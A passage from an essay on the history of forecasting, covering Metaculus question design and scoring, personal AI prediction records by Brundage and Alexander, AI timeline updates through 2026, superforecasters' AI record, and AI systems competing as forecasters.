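LIGO announced its discovery of gravitational waves on 11 February 2016, eleven days after the first question's deadline, so the answer to that question was no. By then Metaculus had a second question with a later deadline, *Will the advanced LIGO team announce the discovery of gravitational waves* (2016).

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Open for forecasts | 2 October to 15 December 2015 | 18 January to 11 February 2016 |
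| Deadline for the announcement | 31 January 2016 | End of March 2016 |
| Forecasters | 10 | 70 |
| Final community forecast | 65% | 75% |
| Outcome | No | Yes |
| Brier score (0 to 1 scale) | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The first score is much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned. LIGO's detectors had picked up the signal on 14 September 2015, before the question opened, but the question required LIGO to "publicly announce" a discovery that met a strict statistical standard. Anyone who correctly expected the upgraded detectors to find something still lost points because a large collaboration takes time to check and publish a result. If the deadline had been two weeks later, the same 65% forecast would have scored 0.12.

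This doesn't excuse the forecast, because the deadline was part of the question. Someone taking the outside view would have asked how long such teams usually take to announce a major discovery, and might well have given a probability below 50%.

The second score doesn't show that 70 people are wiser than ten, either. The 70 had two more months for the announcement to arrive, and they had better evidence. A week before their question opened, the physicist Lawrence Krauss had tweeted that more than one person had confirmed a rumor of a detection, according to Physics Today's *Rumors of gravitational-wave detection by LIGO stirs physics community* (2016). The press also knew about the February announcement in advance, so a final forecast of 75% looks too low.

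Metaculus later introduced questions that let forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. This format would have suited the LIGO question better, since forecasters could have put most of their probability on February instead of forecasting against a single cut-off date.

Other questions had wording problems. One was titled "Will the experimental Wendelstein 7-X stellarator fusion device be a success?", but success meant confining plasma for at least ten minutes by 15 February 2016, and a reactor that worked well could still miss that date. Another was about whether the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger to humanity, would move closer to midnight. One part of the question required only that the clock advance, while another required it to reach two minutes to midnight. The clock then moved by half a minute, the first time it had moved by that amount, which met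 only the first condition.

### Why did so few people care?

In August 2017, Scott Alexander asked in the Slate Star Codex post *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* why prediction aggregation had attracted so little attention when it seemed to work. Nobody bet money on Metaculus, so it didn't face the gambling laws, or the disgust at the idea of profiting from terrorist attacks, that people had blamed for the slow spread of prediction markets. Alexander wrote that Tetlock's experiments had proved the approach, and wondered why investors weren't paying superforecasters for advice.

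Readers pointed out that Good Judgment Inc., a commercial successor to the Good Judgment Project, and several smaller consultancies were trying to sell forecasting. One reader doubted that forecasting tournaments were clearly better than a team of smart people with sensible incentives, which would make the tournaments hard to sell.

Aguirre replied that Metaculus's main challenge was a lack of time and money, since its few staff were busy and it was operating on perhaps a fiftieth of what Tetlock had spent. Most companies have no crowd to consult. He added that decision-makers want certainty, which a probability of 60% or even 80% doesn't give them, and that they stop believing the numbers when an unlikely event happens. Aguirre considered this "not wholly irrational", because someone who hears "70%" from an analyst usually can't tell whether that number is right. A platform with a long record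 can help by showing how often its past 70% forecasts came true, although a new question may be unlike the old ones.

Robin Hanson, the economist best known for promoting prediction markets, said that companies often shut down their internal markets after a market's forecast contradicted someone important and proved correct. For example, a project leader promises to meet a deadline, traders bet on a delay, and the project is late. Hanson also doubted that many people would make predictions just for the score, and put more hope in organizations that would pay for answers they needed.

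Another reader thought Alexander was impatient, because *Superforecasting* was only two years old and websites that average election polls had taken about a decade to become widespread.

Rationalists and effective altruists had been slow too. A reader named Evan had spent a couple of years trying to interest them in forecasting and had given up, complaining that few in the rationalist community besides Hanson had acted on the idea. Christian Kleineidam disagreed, citing CFAR's calibration game, Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant to Tetlock, and PredictionBook. Both accounts can be true, since a few people had built tools or funded research while many more had read about forecasting and done nothing further.

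### Copying the crowd

Alexander complained that he had to cover part of the screen with his hand to avoid seeing other people's forecasts before making his own. If early forecasts influence later ones, a hundred forecasts may contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. Aguirre was considering hiding the community forecast until enough people had answered. He noted that a prediction market can't hide its forecast this way, because traders always see the current price.

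Some people deliberately copied other forecasters. On Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Tetlock's project, one reader based most forecasts on those of selected superforecasters. After seven months away, the reader still had a score well above the median and concluded that it was possible, at least partly, to "game the system".

Metaculus rewarded users less for matching the crowd, but they could still gain by copying the few forecasters who were better than the crowd. Copying a good forecaster is a sensible way to reach an accurate probability, but it adds no new evidence to the combined forecast and makes a user's score a poor guide to how well they would forecast alone.

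### Who should write the questions?

Alexander thought a forecasting site might become popular if anyone could post a question and if its scores rewarded people for being right when others were wrong. PredictionBook let anyone post questions, and people used it for predictions about their relationships or the next chapter of Alexander's novel. But it had no meaningful way to compare users' records, since someone could look very accurate by predicting with certainty that the sun would rise. Metaculus had better scoring, but Alexander believed it didn't let users ask their own questions and so would never be as much fun.

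Aguirre corrected him, saying that anyone could suggest a question, but most suggestions were vague or ambiguous and needed editing. He planned to add private questions that users could settle themselves, without earning points for the leaderboard. This was a reasonable compromise, since people tracking their own relationships need a record of their predictions more than a ranking.

A former leading player on SciCast, a science prediction market, gave an example of why editing matters. SciCast had asked how far a ball would travel when someone in a robotic exoskeleton kicked it at the opening of the 2014 World Cup, but a child grabbed the ball while it was still moving. Canceling the question could have cost traders money even if they had already sold their positions. Canceling did less harm on Metaculus because players had staked nothing.

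Careful editing can't help with questions that nobody thinks to ask. Steve Sailer, a writer hostile to immigration, argued that forecasters had missed the decisive event of 2015, Angela Merkel's decision to admit large numbers of refugees to Germany. Somebody would have had to imagine that decision before a tournament could include it, and politicians could make far too many surprising decisions to list. Another reader noted that a question written in early 1997 about the future leader in internet search could not have named Google, which did not exist yet. It could have included "some future startup" as an answer, but that would have been of little use to an investor.

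The objection also applies to the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters answered questions that IARPA supplied. Even an excellent Brier score shows only how well people answered the questions they were given, and doesn't cover events those questions left out. Aguirre's method for estimating catastrophic risks has the same weakness, because a chain that starts with protests in Estonia can't include a war that starts somewhere nobody considered.

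In 2025 Aguirre told the podcaster Daniel Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to the Future of Life Institute, because the difference between 70% and 80% hardly ever changes a decision. There were exceptions. Metaculus users had thought war in Ukraine more likely than most people did, and Aguirre believed that some people had left the country because of their forecast. He found that the useful part was more often deciding what one needed to know and turning it into a question with a definite answer.

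## Forecasting AI progress and timelines, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, partly because of an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Holden Karnofsky (2016), who ran the organization, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

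He found little in surveys or past trends to base the number on. In the survey he thought most useful, leading AI researchers were asked when there would be a 10% chance of AI that can do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024, but he suspected that they had answered without much thought. He relied more on three young researchers he knew, with whom he had long conversations about the remaining technical problems, and warned that they were not a representative sample.

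*What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the deadline as 2036. The forecast could come true earlier, but it can't fail until then, and even in 2036 a single outcome will reveal little. If transformative AI hasn't arrived, a 10% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.01 and a 30% forecast will earn 0.09, both good scores on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. If it has arrived, the 10% forecast will earn 0.81, even though events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The forecast is also hard to score because "at least 10%" is compatible with 60%. People may also disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived, since Karnofsky admitted that even his more detailed definition left plenty of room for judgment.

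The estimate was still useful for making a decision. Karnofsky wrote that without it, AI would probably have remained a focus area but at a lower priority. People who disagreed could dispute a specific number, even though nobody could yet use it to judge his skill as a forecaster.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, chose questions he could settle within a year. He published his forecasts in January 2017 and graded them the following January. Several of the forecasts were about Atari games, which researchers used to compare learning programs. A result of 100% on these games equals a professional games tester's score.

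| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300% to 500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score is 400% to 500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500% to 4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches an older one on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Superhuman scores in the Labyrinth game environment | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
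| Superhuman score in the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Impressive advance in transfer learning (using skills from one task in another) | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| One of the top three StarCraft programs uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| No human beats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |

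Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported a Brier score of 0.22 on the 0 to 1 scale, where always answering 50% gives 0.25. His formula mistakenly includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he was leaving out, about what methods would help with transfer learning. The eleven errors in the table average 0.21.

Brundage thought this only slightly better than chance, which is a little harsh. Most of his probabilities were 60% or 70%, and if they were all exactly right, his expected score would be about 0.19. They implied that seven or eight forecasts would come true, and seven did. But the last two forecasts in the table were easy, and without them his score would be 0.26.

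Brundage's Brier score also depends on how he settled the first three Atari forecasts. A program called Ape-X reached a median of 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best comparable program without that advantage reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs whom Brundage consulted, believed that all three forecasts would have failed in a like-for-like comparison. Grading them that way would raise the score to 0.30. Brundage counted them as true because he had not mentioned computing power in the forecasts.

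He overestimated progress in all four of his misses. He had trusted a few optimistic experts on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, and had mistaken excitement about transfer learning for a sign that success was near. He did best when he extended a trend on a graph. He decided to look for more skeptics, stay closer to subjects he knew and word his forecasts more precisely.

*Superforecasting* seems to have had little direct influence here. Brundage's reading list includes Metaculus and Muehlhauser's work for Open Philanthropy, but not the book. He had also been posting AI forecasts on Twitter since at least April 2016.

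### Alexander's five-year list

Scott Alexander's February 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Five More Years*, included seven numbered predictions about AI. McCluskey gave his own probabilities for the same statements. The table omits the seventh, about whether AI risk would feel more widely accepted as a field, because its outcome was subjective. Alexander gave a 50% chance that it would.

| Prediction for February 2023 | Alexander | McCluskey | Came true? |
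|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can hail a driverless car in one or more US cities | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes |
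| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes |

Alexander graded the whole list in February 2023. In Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), McCluskey judged that he had done much worse than Alexander on trucks and car prices, and about the same on the other AI predictions. Based on the outcomes in the table, Alexander's average Brier score is 0.06 and McCluskey's is 0.17, on the 0 to 1 scale. The StarCraft result is debatable because the professionals DeepMind's program beat in December 2018 were not the world's best, but both men had given it 70%, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Six questions are too few to establish who is the better forecaster.

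Alexander had also predicted that AI would produce "various spectacular achievements" and that nobody would admit they meant anything broader. The prediction has no probability and no clear test, though many readers would call it perceptive.

Interest in scoring AI predictions extended beyond the rationalist community. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates for AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He did this because of the "immense amount of hype" he saw in these fields. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) described the paid driverless taxi rides available in San Francisco in 2022, which support scoring Alexander's first prediction as a "yes".

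### Does the outside view work for AI?

In a 2019 review for AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, Kokotajlo concluded that AI forecasters should use the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". He noted that forecasts using comparison classes had scored well in the Good Judgment Project, and that simple trend extrapolations had beaten the experts in Tetlock's earlier study.

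Kokotajlo recognized that this evidence came from geopolitical questions, mostly about the next year, and did not directly test forecasts of AI decades ahead. One superforecaster told him that continued falls in the price of computer hardware were probably easy to predict, but that it was very difficult to predict the appearance of new technologies. Kokotajlo answered that people who did well on one type of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, so they seemed to have general skills. That is some reason for optimism, but all those questions concerned familiar kinds of events and were soon resolved.

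Another difficulty with the outside view is that it doesn't determine which base rate to start from. Kokotajlo cited Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own set of similar cases. Karnofsky had mentioned two revolutions on the scale of transformative AI in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. The chance of such a revolution in any 20-year period is about 0.4% at a rate of two in 10,000 years, but about 7% at a rate of one in 300.

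By 2021 Kokotajlo thought the concept of the "outside view" was doing more harm than good among rationalists and effective altruists. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he argued that people had stretched the term to cover many different things, including deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds weird. This let them cite Tetlock's research in support of methods it had never tested. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

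### From AI Impacts to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo also published a year-by-year story in 2021 about AI up to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become far more capable than people. The team drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached the end, then discarded the draft and started again.

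The method is in some tension with the research Kokotajlo had reviewed, since in 2019 he had passed on Tetlock's warning that people find vivid stories more probable than they should. But a detailed story also makes many claims that people can check. Readers often took the year in the title as the central estimate, so in November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Their medians were somewhat later.

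*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, and averaging the individual predictions differently gave 75% or 84% even before that revision. The scenario didn't attach a probability to each event, so these figures measure pace and are not Brier scores.

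Kokotajlo and his co-authors changed their timelines several times in 2026. They relied heavily on the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that this length seemed to be doubling about every four months, faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

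In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

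They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. METR's estimate was also uncertain, since the group would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Many other people shortened their timelines in response, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also found plenty of skeptics. Frequent updating is good practice by Tetlock's standards, but a forecast that moves by more than a year within three months is hard for other people to use in planning.

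### The superforecasters' record on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally joined mixed teams in which they tried to persuade each other. The organizers could not score forecasts for 2100, so they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

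The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median for AI experts was 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gaps between the two groups. The median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

In 2025 the institute scored the AI questions from the tournament that could already be answered. One was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the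 superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

Four questions about AI are a small sample, and they all concerned the same fast-moving technology. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but the results don't show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

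Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. On a newer panel run by the institute, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

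Todd, who had joined the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

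These forecasts failed even though they took the past into account. Todd explained that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that he had placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a cautious use of the outside view, and it would have worked if progress had slowed again. Brundage had made the opposite error in 2017, so a general rule to expect more progress than other people do, or to expect less, would not have helped in both periods.

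Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd agreed that the effect had been small. Some of the most prominent optimists did poorly. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades well-known public predictions, had settled five by September 2026, and only the Olympiad medal prediction had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

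### The Metaculus date for general AI

Metaculus users have been forecasting the arrival of general AI since August 2020, on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges try to tell it from a person using text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question under the same title and with the same definition.

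An AI that could do all the work of a research laboratory's scientists would not satisfy this question if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the model car. A forecast date for it is therefore a poor guide to when AI might transform research.

The median has moved in both directions. It was January 2032 when the Metaculus question had 1,437 forecasters, and April 2030 when it had 1,499. Around the end of October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters, it was June 2033, according to the page for an easier question by Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user. The middle half of the forecast then ran from October 2028 to June 2045. This forecast predates the 2026 results that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines.

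The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't require the AI to assemble a model car. The Decoder, a news site about AI, once reported a median of January 2026 for it, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. The two dates are so far apart that at least one of the forecasts must be badly wrong.

Definitions also explain part of the disagreement between groups. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compared several forecasts made in 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI in 2027 in his *State of AI Report* without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee objected that nobody could properly grade Benaich's prediction, although Benaich's report does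 grade its own forecasts each year. The panel's forecast is much easier to grade, but its accuracy may not be known for decades.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. On ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that compares people with AI models, the median member of the public once ranked second, behind superforecasters. By October 2025 the median member of the public ranked 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, which still placed the best humans ahead of the AI models.

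In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Winning one contest takes some luck, so Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) is better evidence of general skill. On Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

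The bots may do well partly because they can easily keep updating their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, members of the elite teams updated theirs far more often than other participants. However, the bots' tie was on questions that settled within months, and nobody yet knows whether bots can forecast AI ten years ahead any better than people can.
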